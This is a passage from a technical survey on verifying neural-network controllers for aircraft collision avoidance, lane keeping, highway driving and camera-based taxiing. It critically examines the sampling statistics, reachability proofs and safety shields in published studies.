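The first array was clearly less safe than the table. The data show that the final array is about as safe as the table, since its advantage could easily be due to chance. The increase in reversals is not in doubt, since it is more than 50 standard errors.

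However, the researchers probably tested the systems on the same encounters, not on independent samples. In the first comparison, an almost lossless compressed table had an NMAC probability of $1.545 \times 10^{-4}$, against $1.546 \times 10^{-4}$ for the original. With independent samples, the difference would typically be about a hundred times as large. For the second comparison, the researchers describe a single set of 10 million encounters.

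When two systems fly through the same encounters, those in which both fail cancel out of the difference between their failure counts. The standard error of that difference is the square root of the number of encounters in which exactly one fails. If the table and the final array both failed in 1,300 encounters, the table failed alone in 172 and the array alone in 151. The standard error would then be $\sqrt{323} \approx 18$, and the array's advantage of 21 would be 1.2 standard errors. For the advantage to reach 1.96 standard errors, the two would have to fail together in at least 1,405 encounters, about 95% of the table's NMACs. Using the same encounters for both systems would also make the first array's deficit even more certain.

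Julian, Lopez and colleagues state that each encounter in the first comparison was weighted for its relative probability, so the encounters may also have had unequal weights. If the weights were equal, the network's advantage in that comparison would be about 2.0 standard errors, but this figure means little without the actual weights.

If the second comparison was weighted too, its uncertainty could be larger or smaller than the table above suggests. If a few heavily weighted encounters dominate, the NMACs might be only as informative as a quarter as many unweighted ones, which would halve the results to 3.2 and 0.2 standard errors. If the testers drew dangerous encounters ten times as often and gave each a tenth of the weight, the results would rise to 20.5 and 1.2. In both cases, the final array's advantage, which is the second figure, would still be compatible with chance.

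### Working backward from a collision

A low average failure rate can hide situations in which the controller always fails. Bak and Tran looked for such situations by working backward from a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the controller's commands, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

1. Divide all possible NMACs into small boxes by position, speed, heading, previous command and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude. The first attempt had 1,267,200 boxes.
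2. For each box, compute all states from which the aircraft could have arrived there one second earlier.
3. Round these states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep those for which the networks give the command that leads into the box.
4. Repeat, one second further back each time. If no states remain, the box is unreachable. If the aircraft get more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, a path from a valid start to a collision exists in the rounded system.
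5. Fly that start with the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

In one of the collisions they found, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second. The aircraft are 61,462 feet apart and at the same altitude. The intruder's path crosses behind the ownship from left to right. If both aircraft flew straight on, they would pass about 4,260 feet apart.

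For the first seven seconds, the networks issue no advisory. When the intruder is 54,540 feet away, they begin advising a weak right turn, toward the intruder's path, and continue for 47 seconds. They then advise mostly strong right turns. By the end, the ownship has turned almost 90 degrees and is 254 feet from the intruder, an NMAC that would not have happened without the system.

### Are these the networks from the simulations?

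Bak and Tran's networks are prototypes that *Reluplex* (2017) introduced as a test case for a proof method of the same name. Each has 300 hidden units, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. The NMAC probabilities above come from simulations of different networks, trained with a closely related method. The first comparison tested a single large network, and the second used networks with 270 hidden units each, where the advisory with the highest score is selected.

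Bak and Tran also used the networks' output directly, without the online costs that ACAS Xu applies in flight. The collisions therefore reveal flaws in the prototypes. The final array may have similar flaws, but only running the same analysis on it would show whether it does.

The prototypes are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has entrants check ten properties of single outputs, which makes 186 tasks across the 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. In 2017 some of these took days. One property requires that after a weak left turn, if the aircraft are far apart vertically, the network either continue the turn or declare clear of conflict. *Reluplex* found an input for which it did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

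### Would an encounter model draw such a start?

The intruder in the example flies at about 652 knots. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS X standards assume a maximum ground speed of 600 knots, so a test within the standards would exclude this case. Most of the collisions that Bak and Tran found by uniform sampling were similar. In the collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude, the ownship averaged 79 knots and the intruder never flew slower than 550. An encounter model fitted to radar recordings would probably produce such combinations of speeds very rarely. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, even uniform sampling found only about 7 collisions in 150 million runs.

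Another of their collisions happens at more ordinary speeds, 66 knots for the ownship and 231 for the intruder. About 17 seconds before the end, the command jumps from weak left to strong right, just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the angle causes the collision. Christensen and colleagues also blame it for errors in similar networks, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump.

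An encounter model could sample these speeds, but a test that used it might still miss the collision. The run lasts 159 seconds, while Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model normally starts 40 seconds before closest approach. A run that started that late would leave out most of the turns that bring the ownship into danger.

These collisions are therefore consistent with a very low NMAC probability. But an operator who flies slow drones near fast traffic could encounter such starting conditions far more often than the national average.

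### Guarantees under fixed conditions

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to prove that no collision is possible. Because some versions of ACAS X were not public, they built two simplified systems. HorizontalCAS issues commands to turn, and VerticalCAS issues commands to climb or descend.

Their reachability analysis runs forward in time from the states where the system first becomes active. They divided the possible encounters into cells and used a verification program to find every advisory that the networks might give anywhere in each cell. From these advisories they computed all the cells that the aircraft could reach a second later, and they repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The final set includes some states that the aircraft can't reach, so an NMAC in the set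 does not mean that one can happen.

The proof for HorizontalCAS assumed that the ownship flies at exactly 200 feet per second and turns at exactly the expected rate, while the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second. Under these conditions, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof used 74.1 million cells, and analyzing the networks took 227 processor-hours.

Small deviations in the turn rates broke the proof. The researchers then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks, which gave a guarantee for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second but made the networks issue more alerts. They could not prove safety when both aircraft had the same speed, or when the measured position could be off by 5% of the distance.

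Bak and Tran later analyzed the prototype networks at the same fixed speeds. They proved the rounded version safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours.

The VerticalCAS guarantee was less fragile. It assumed the intruder stays level and the ownship accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared when it starts an ordinary climb or descent. The proof still held when this acceleration varied by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. It also failed when pilots could respond up to three seconds late, because the networks could keep reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. Forbidding a second reversal restored the guarantee.

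Later studies checked networks of this vertical type in other ways. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) sought guarantees about the probability of failure instead of a yes or no answer. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) found unsafe advisories, including one to descend right after an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

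### Safety nets

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues instead accepted that the network will make mistakes and stored the corrections. They ran the trained networks on every grid point of the original table and saved each point where the advisory was wrong, together with the right one. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the stored correction if there is one. Otherwise, it calls the network. This combination, called a safety net, agrees with the table at every grid point by construction.

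They built safety nets for the two simplified systems:

| System | Grid points the networks get right | Networks | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The researchers compare these totals with the 4 GiB they give for a table-based ACAS X. This overstates the saving, because the simplified tables are much smaller. Julian and Kochenderfer give their sizes as 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the reduction is only about eightfold for the horizontal table and five- to sixfold for the vertical one.

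A plain list could achieve this reduction without a neural network. The new networks output only the best advisory, not the scores, so a list with one byte per grid point would store the same information in about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than the safety net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than its list. The horizontal safety net would still be larger than its list because the networks alone take up 3.22 MiB.

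Safety nets may save more on the full ACAS X tables, which have far more states, but the researchers have not tested this. In a full system, the networks would also have to reproduce the scores for uncertain sensors and multiple intruders.

The guarantee is useful for certification because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for evidence that a trained network behaves correctly beyond a finite set of test cases. Checking every grid point provides this evidence for the rounded system. It does not show that the aircraft will avoid each other, since a safety net also reproduces any mistake in the table. Bak and Tran's backward analysis could test whether they do, because it works on systems that, like a safety net, round the state before choosing an advisory.

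## Lane keeping and highway driving: comparing controllers by sampling

Comparing the ACAS Xu networks with their table took millions of encounters because near mid-air collisions are rare. Many questions about driving controllers need far fewer runs. An engineer may only want to know whether a car returns to the middle of its lane within a few seconds at least 90% of the time, or whether a neural network does this about as quickly as the conventional controller it would replace.

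### Testing against a threshold

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested whether a controller meets a requirement with a probability above a threshold $p$. Their test adds runs in batches and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After $N$ runs with $T$ passes, it calculates

$$\alpha_N = \begin{cases}\Pr(X \le T) & \text{if } T/N < p\\ \Pr(X \ge T) & \text{if } T/N > p,\end{cases}$$

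where $X$ is the number of passes that $N$ runs would produce if the pass probability were exactly $p$. This is one side of the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. Once $\alpha_N$ drops to the permitted error, such as 5%, the test reports whether the probability lies above or below the threshold.

With a threshold of 90%, the test needs 29 runs for a controller that passes every run, as in the zero-failure rule, but only two for one that fails every run, because $0.1^2$ is 1%. The test takes longest when the true probability is close to the threshold.

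None of the three benchmarks was a lane keeper, but a neural network controlled each of them:

- An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The requirement is $\Diamond_{[0,t]}(x > 0.6)$, meaning that the car's position $x$ passes the hilltop within $t$ seconds.
- A two-legged robot has to walk a given distance in five seconds without falling, drifting sideways or tilting by more than 45 degrees.
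- An electromagnet has to hold a second magnet near a target height, with a limit on the total error over five seconds.

At 99% confidence, the slowest tests took about 160 runs and 0.2 seconds for the car, 160 runs and 0.6 seconds for the robot, and 330 runs and 55 seconds for the magnet. The robot's network, with two layers of 400 neurons, was too large for the proof tools of the time.

In the tests, the car's probability of reaching the top was below 30% with a limit of four seconds, between 30% and 60% with seven seconds, and between 60% and 90% with ten. Zarei and colleagues write that the car meets the 90% threshold at ten seconds, but their results table does not support this. The table lists "True" for the 90% threshold at both ten seconds and four seconds, and the four-second test needed only two to four runs. So few runs can refute a 90% threshold but can't confirm it, so "True"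 must mean that the probability is below the threshold. The thresholds in the robot's table also don't match the text, so its results are hard to use. The researchers did not change any of the controllers as a result of the tests.

### The price of stopping early

Zarei and colleagues state that the test gives the right answer with at least the requested confidence. But it recalculates an exact bound after every batch and stops when the result looks good enough, which is the mistake Budde and colleagues warned about.

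Suppose the threshold is 50%, the true probability is 49%, and the test checks after every run with a permitted error of 5%. It wrongly reports "above" if the first 5 runs all pass, which happens 2.8% of the time. If it has not already stopped, it also gives the wrong answer after 7 passes in 8 runs or 9 passes in 11. After 11 runs, the total chance of a wrong answer is 5.6%, and it keeps growing. As the true probability gets closer to the threshold, the final error rate approaches one half.

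The researchers repeated each test 100 times and counted how often the answer agreed with the majority. In one of the magnet tests, which had a nominal confidence of 95%, only 92 of the 100 answers agreed. This could be chance, since a true error rate of 5% would produce eight or more disagreements about 13% of the time. Agreement with the majority is also a weak check, because the majority can be wrong.

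### Can a network replace a conventional lane keeper?

Wang, Zarei and colleagues (*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021) compared neural lane-keeping controllers with one that uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller predicts the car's path ahead and solves an optimization problem to find the best steering. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained networks to imitate the MPC controller.

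They wanted to know whether the car would still return to the center of the lane as quickly. Let $F(\tau)$ be the probability that the car has come within a set distance of the center line by time $\tau$ with the network steering, and $G(\tau)$ the same probability with MPC. The two systems conform if

$$\max_\tau |F(\tau) - G(\tau)| < c,$$

where the engineer chooses the tolerance $c$. This one condition covers every possible time limit.

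The test replaces $F$ and $G$ with the shares observed in the sampled runs and calls the largest difference $D$. Statisticians know this as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. The verdict is "conforms" if $D < c$ and "does not conform" if $D > c$. With $n$ runs per controller and a permitted error $\delta$, the test stops when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{(D-c)^2}.$$

For example, suppose five cars under MPC reach the center after 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0 seconds, and five under a network take 1.3, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4 seconds. After 1.6 seconds, four of the five MPC cars have arrived but only one of the network cars has, so the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The difference is never larger, so $D = 0.6$. With $c = 0.25$ and 95% confidence, five runs each are too few for the test to stop. If $D$ stays at 0.6, the test stops after 31 runs each. With $c = 0.55$, it would need 1,476 runs each,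 because $D$ is so close to the tolerance $c$.

In the experiment, the car drove at 15 meters per second and started up to a meter off center and up to 45 degrees off course. The table shows the results at 99% confidence for networks with 30 and 45 neurons per layer.

| Tolerance $c$ | Runs, 30 neurons | Verdict | Runs, 45 neurons | Time, 45 neurons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 43 | does not conform | 10,000 | 9.6 s | conforms |
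| 0.25 | 25 | does not conform | 950 | 0.32 s | does not conform |
| 0.10 | 18 | does not conform | 210 | 0.04 s | does not conform |
| 0.05 | 16 | does not conform | 130 | 0.03 s | does not conform |

The times probably leave out the driving simulations. The time per run rises with the number of runs, as it would if the computer spent most of that time recalculating $D$.

The 30-neuron network is clearly a poor substitute, since $D$ was close to 1. For the 45-neuron network, $D$ was about 0.36, and the researchers conclude that a large enough network can replace the MPC controller. That conclusion is generous, because a difference of 0.36 means that at some moment, for example, 90% of the cars with one controller have reached the center but only 54% of those with the other.

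Larger networks did not close the gap. In a separate comparison with 200 runs per controller, $D$ was 0.31 for 45 neurons, 0.31 for 60 and 0.35 for 300. The researchers attribute the increase at 300 neurons to overfitting, but with so few runs each value could be off by about 0.14 at 95% confidence.

This test also has a flawed stopping rule. The published proof takes the confidence for a fixed number of runs and applies it whenever the test stops. This matters little for the 30-neuron network, where the difference is huge. The flaw is more likely to affect the one favorable verdict, because there $D$ is only 0.04 below the tolerance.

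Conformance also leaves out things an engineer would want to know. $D$ does not show which controller is faster, so a network that improved on MPC could fail. A car counts as having arrived the first time it comes near the center line, even if it then overshoots to the other side. Two controllers can also have identical distributions while behaving differently from every starting point. If one reaches the center line in one second from the left and three from the right, and the other does the reverse, $D$ is zero when both sides are equally likely. Running both controllers from the same starting points and comparing the paired results would reveal this difference.

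The comparison gave the researchers a reason to reject the 30-neuron network, but they did not use it to retrain or redesign any of the others.

### Mapping the safe starting positions

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, tested a lane-keeping controller trained with deep Q-learning. They wanted to map the starting positions from which it works, as in the Racetrack heat maps, but without running a separate test for every cell.

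Their method gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. The further the value is from zero, the clearer the result. One requirement was $\Box_{[2,15]}(|e| < 0.025)$, which means the car's distance $e$ from the center line must stay below 0.025 meters between 2 and 15 seconds into the run. Overshooting the line by 0.025 meters or more in that period therefore counts as a failure. The robustness value is 0.025 minus the largest distance in that period.

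The method works as follows.

1. Run 100 simulations from random starts in a region and calculate their robustness values.
2. Use half of them to fit a surrogate model, a simple function that predicts the robustness value from the start.
3. Measure the prediction errors on the other half. For a 95% level, take the 49th smallest of the 50 errors and call it $d$.
4. If the lowest prediction anywhere in the region is greater than $d$, label the region safe. If the highest prediction is below $-d$, label it unsafe. Otherwise split the region and repeat.

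Suppose $d$ is 0.004. A region whose lowest prediction is 0.010 is safe, because subtracting the error still leaves 0.006. If the lowest prediction is 0.002 and the highest is 0.010, the method has to split the region.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of conformal inference, which gives a valid error margin even if the surrogate model is inaccurate. An inaccurate model has larger errors, which widen the margin and leave more regions undecided.

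The starts were up to 0.3 meters off course, with headings up to 0.2 radians (11 degrees) off. The lane keeper kept its heading error within the 0.4 radian limit across the whole area of starts. For the stricter requirement on distance, 77% of the area was safe, 22% unsafe and just under 1% undecided. The unsafe share includes some regions that had reached the minimum size and contained at least one failing run.

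"Safe" here means that a random start from the region meets the requirement with probability at least 95%, so up to one start in twenty may fail. The 95% is also an average over possible random sets of 100 simulations, and an unlucky set can give a lower pass probability. The zero-failure test is more informative because it gives the pass probability and the confidence separately.

The researchers suggest using such maps to choose safe operating conditions, but they did not change the lane keeper. A later journal version by Qin, Xia and colleagues, *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, adds a comparison with methods that estimate risk.

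### A highway driver with a safety shield

In highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, a car has to drive fast among other vehicles without hitting them. Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel trained a network to do this on a three-lane road, using deep Q-learning (Vu 2025, *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*). Once a second, the network chooses among five actions: faster, slower, keep speed, and change lane to the left or right.

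With the simulator's default rewards, the trained network crashed in almost 60% of runs. The penalty for a crash was 1 point, and driving at top speed earned 0.5 points per second. Two seconds at top speed therefore offset the crash penalty, although a crash also ended the chance of later rewards. In response to this crash rate, the researchers doubled both the crash penalty and the reward for staying in the right-hand lane, then trained a second network.

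The researchers also added a safety shield, a set of rules that blocks dangerous actions. They wrote the rules in B, a formal specification language, and ran them in ProB, a tool that executes and checks B models. Each second, ProB works out which actions the rules allow, and the network then picks the allowed action it rates highest.

| Action | When the shield blocks it |
|---|---|
| Faster | The vehicle ahead is less than 40 m away |
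| Keep speed | The vehicle ahead is less than 30 m away |
| Slower | The vehicle ahead is less than 10 m away and the shield allows a lane change |
| Change lane | A vehicle on that side is within 10 m, or is 10–30 m ahead and slower, or is 10–20 m behind and faster |

In the Racetrack tests, Gros and colleagues chose not to fall back on the network's best allowed action because this would have hidden the network's defects. A shield deliberately falls back on an allowed action, so a tester needs separate runs with and without it to tell how much of the safety comes from the network.

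Vu reports that hand-written shields can improve on unshielded networks. But they use fixed distances regardless of speed. Suppose a car is driving at 30 meters per second behind one going 20, both can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and the driver reacts after one second. If the car ahead brakes to a stop, it travels 40 meters. The car behind travels 30 meters before reacting and another 90 while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 80 meters, but the shield would let it stay at 30 meters per second.

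Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, takes speed into account in this way. Vu later found that it made the highway driver safer.

### When "slower" makes the car go faster

Leuschel, Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk turned the highway driver into a case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. They supplied a written specification, the simulator and trained networks. Other teams then tried to make the driver safe. *Safety enforcement for autonomous vehicles using Asmeta* describes a program that enforces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety while the car drives. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* presents a shield that searches possible futures only as far as its next check.

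Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tried to prove safety for driving in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. For a car that keeps its speed behind another, their condition on the gap between them is

$$\text{gap} > v_e T + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

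Here $v_e$ is the speed of the controlled car, $v_o$ the speed of the car ahead, and $T$ the longest time between two decisions. The controlled car can always brake at a rate of at least $b$, and the car ahead brakes at no more than $B$. With the numbers from the example above, this gives the same 80 meters. The researchers proved that if the controller always satisfies this condition and similar ones for braking and accelerating, the car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip.

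The proof did not apply to the supplied networks because the simulator did not match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 meters per second, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed toward that target. If the car was driving at 10 meters per second and the target was 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up.

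A proof about the specification therefore does not apply to a network that drives in this simulator. Sampling correctly measures how often the simulated car crashes, but the result does not describe the car in the specification.

The same mismatch could undermine a shield. Vu's rules always allow "slower" when they block every other action, but this last resort is not safe if "slower" can speed the car up. Vu's method can catch such errors because ProB compares the result of each action with the effect specified in the model. After "faster", for example, the speed must not have dropped by more than 0.05 meters per second.

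Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and trained a new network that directly makes the car brake, keep its speed or accelerate. They note that in other projects the simulator may be right and the model wrong.

### No crashes in 1,000 runs, but thousands of unsafe regions

The new network drove well in the ordinary simulator, where other cars rarely brake hard. The researchers then made the car ahead perform an emergency stop and weakened the controlled car's brakes to the minimum in the specification. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 99.0% to 99.9% for the crash rate. Every run started in a state that met the condition for safe braking, so a good driver could have avoided every crash.

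Prebet and colleagues repeated the test with two safeguards. One replaces an unsafe action with braking, and the other lets the network choose among the safe actions. Neither version crashed in 1,000 runs, which puts the crash probability below 0.37% at 95% confidence.

They also used a proof tool to search for every situation in which the network alone chooses an unsafe action. The search took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions of such situations. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard.

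In response, the researchers changed the training so that other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each step, and 80% of training runs began in states where safe braking was possible. They also made the network smaller to speed up the proof, and gave the car reliable full-strength brakes. The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking car ahead, though the stronger brakes may explain part of the improvement.

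The proof tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from them led to 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead. This is consistent with the clean test, since 1,000 random runs can easily miss rare crashes that the proof tool searches for directly. The region count doesn't measure how likely a crash is, because regions differ in size and many may be rare in traffic. The count also can't be compared with the earlier 14,917, because the second search covered up to five cars and the first only two.

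In 40 of the simulations with a braking car ahead, and 181 in ordinary traffic, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the proof had ruled out. The cause was again the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps. With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the network's own driving still led to a crash.

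## Controllers that steer from camera images

The networks in the earlier sections received numbers, such as a car's position or the distance to an intruder. Many real controllers steer from camera images instead. To test one in a closed loop, the simulator has to render an image at every step. That image depends on more than the machine's state, since the same spot on a runway looks different at dawn, in rain or with a shadow across the centerline. The tester therefore needs a probability distribution over light, weather and surface textures as well as starting states. The result also depends on how closely the rendered images resemble real ones.

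Rendering camera images slows each run. The aircraft taxiing test described below used runs of 30 simulated seconds. If the simulator works in real time, 4,000 such runs take about 33 hours. The 10 million encounters in the second ACAS Xu comparison would take more than nine years at that rate.

### Bayesian steering networks in CARLA

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) tested networks that turn the image from a car's front camera directly into a steering angle. The networks were Bayesian, meaning that training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. If networks drawn from this distribution produce different steering angles for the same image, the controller's output for that image is uncertain.

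Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so the researchers compared three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples many sets of weights, variational inference fits a normal distribution to the weights, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network. In each case, the car took the steering angle with the highest predicted probability. All training images showed clear weather at noon.

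In the main test, the car approached a roundabout in CARLA and had to take the first exit. It had to stay inside a marked safe region $X$ for the whole run:

$$\Box_{[0,T]}\,(s \in X).$$

Michelmore and colleagues used the Hoeffding bound with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ to set the number of runs, but they state neither $\delta$ nor the number of runs. The bound requires 738 runs at 95% confidence and 1,060 at 99%.

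| Approximation | Weather | Estimated probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | All conditions | 0.766 |
| Variational inference | All conditions | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All except rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | All conditions | 0.58 |

The network with Monte Carlo dropout was the only one that never failed in the clear weather it had trained on, but it failed badly in rain.

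The figure of 0.58 depends heavily on how often it rained in the test. Even if the car failed every rainy run, about a third of the runs must have been rainy to lower the average from 0.87 to 0.58. Where it rains on 5% of drives, the same network would stay safe at least 83% of the time. The difference between 0.766 and 0.91 is larger than the two error margins combined, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

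The researchers expect that retraining the dropout network in all weathers would make it perfectly safe on this turn, but they did not try it. They recommend using such tests to decide which images to collect next.

### Uncertainty as a warning signal

Michelmore and colleagues also used the networks' uncertainty while the car was driving. For each image, they estimated the probability that a network drawn from the distribution would choose nearly the same steering angle as the car. The Hoeffding bound applies to this estimate too, but the samples are drawn networks instead of runs.

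If this decision confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, it braked and asked the operator to take over. The car also slowed if another measure of disagreement, mutual information, exceeded 0.45.

One test of the warnings placed a stationary vehicle 40 meters ahead. In unfamiliar conditions without the warnings, the car controlled by the network trained with variational inference crashed in every run. The warnings raised its estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05.

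The network had not improved at steering around obstacles, and a car that always stopped would also count as safe, so the researchers repeated the test in conditions the network had been trained on. The car stayed safe in every run and never signaled for the operator to take over.

The researchers chose the thresholds after watching how the uncertainty rose in earlier runs toward an obstacle. A different kind of hazard might not produce the same rise, and a network's output can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

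### TaxiNet leaves the centerline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses the image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centerline. A conventional steering program uses these estimates to turn the aircraft.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested a neural network-based taxiing system in the flight simulator X-Plane for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. Boeing did not at first tell them which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps.

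Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Because many test runs began further away, the researchers allowed ten seconds to get there:

$$\Diamond_{[0,10]}\,\Box\,(|d| \le 1.5),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the centerline in meters.

A program in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, defined the test conditions. The time of day was drawn uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm. Two-thirds of runs had no rain, and the rest had rain with matching clouds. The aircraft started up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline, up to 30 degrees off course and anywhere along 2,000 meters of runway.

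In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the specification only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers then plotted the robustness value of each run against the conditions and found several causes:

- **Dim light.** The system consistently failed in the early morning.
- **The aircraft's own shadow.** On cloudless afternoons, the shadow moved across the image and performance fluctuated. When the researchers switched off shadows in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared.
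- **A runway intersection.** About 1,450 meters along, another runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Here the aircraft veered off the runway completely.

Extreme starting angles and distances caused further failures. When the researchers repeated the failed tests with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the specification every time, so the steering program was not at fault.

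### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers generated new training images from the same Scenic program and kept the training set the same size. They trained one network on random images and another on images spread more evenly over the range of conditions. For a third, they raised the share of images from the stretch around the intersection from 20% to 50%, and the share from the start of the runway from 20% to 35%.

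| Network | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread images | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images of difficult places | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. At the intersection, the third network rarely left the runway but still strayed several meters from the centerline. Over the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other retrained networks, much as extra training in hard cells could worsen a Racetrack network's performance elsewhere.

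Adding images to an existing training set worked less well. The researchers trained the random-image network further with 20% more images. It then met the specification in 85% of runs when the extra images were ordinary ones, and in 73% when they were images of the intersection.

Most of this study is falsification and debugging. The researchers used a search algorithm to shift the test conditions toward failures. After about 1,200 runs, it placed 79% of starts between 1,400 and 1,600 meters along the runway. The search located the weak spot but, like other falsification, did not estimate a failure rate.

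The random runs support an estimate because they all came from one fixed distribution. Fremont and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 4,000 runs the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for the original 55.2% and about 1.1 for the final 86%. The overall improvement is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be. Since there was only one network of each kind, the runs don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

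These failure rates also don't describe ordinary taxiing, where an aircraft seldom starts 8 meters off the centerline. The retrained networks had an advantage in the test, because their training images came from the same program as the test conditions, or from a modified version of it. The gain might be smaller at a different airport. The researchers call a 14% failure rate clearly unacceptable for a safety-critical system.

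### Replacing the camera with error probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, modeled TaxiNet's outputs with measured error rates instead of rendering images. They obtained these rates by running the network once on 11,108 labeled images. The aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 of them, and the network classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as turned to one side and 148 as turned to the other. In the model, an aircraft heading straight therefore gets these three readings with probabilities 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

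The aircraft's position falls into one of five classes and its heading into one of three. Simple rules determine how the aircraft steers for each reading and where it moves next. These rules and the error probabilities form a Markov chain, from which the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees off course. A calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

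A smaller example shows the method. Suppose an aircraft is either centered or drifting. When it is centered, the network misreads the image with probability 0.1 and the aircraft starts to drift. When it is drifting, a correct reading brings it back, but a misreading, with probability 0.2, takes it off the taxiway. If $c_n$ and $d_n$ are the probabilities of leaving within $n$ steps from each state, then

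$$c_n = 0.9\,c_{n-1} + 0.1\,d_{n-1}, \qquad d_n = 0.2 + 0.8\,c_{n-1}, \qquad c_0 = d_0 = 0.$$

Starting from the center, the probability of leaving is 2% within two steps and 15.6% within ten.

If these error probabilities had come from only 100 images per state, with 10 and 20 misreadings, the exact 95% intervals would be 4.9% to 17.6% and 12.7% to 29.2%. Putting both lower ends and then both upper ends into the equations gives a range of 5% to 35% for ten steps. The confidence that both intervals are correct is at least 90%. Errors in the measured probabilities can therefore grow considerably in the final result.

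Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such intervals for TaxiNet with a tool called FACT, which could handle no more than four steps within two hours. They left out misreadings that never occurred in the data. In a three-step check on one property, including these misreadings hardly changed the interval.

Another version of this system has a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the network's internal activity resembles a known pattern of mistakes. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images and raised the accuracy on heading from 70% to 76%, which lowered the calculated failure probabilities. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, this would happen with probability $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart look almost the same, so if the guard rejects one, it will probably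 reject the next too.

### Do errors depend only on the current state?

The whole Markov chain relies on a similar assumption, that each step draws a new random image for the current state. The failures in X-Plane suggest this is false, since a shadow or an intersection stays in view for many frames.

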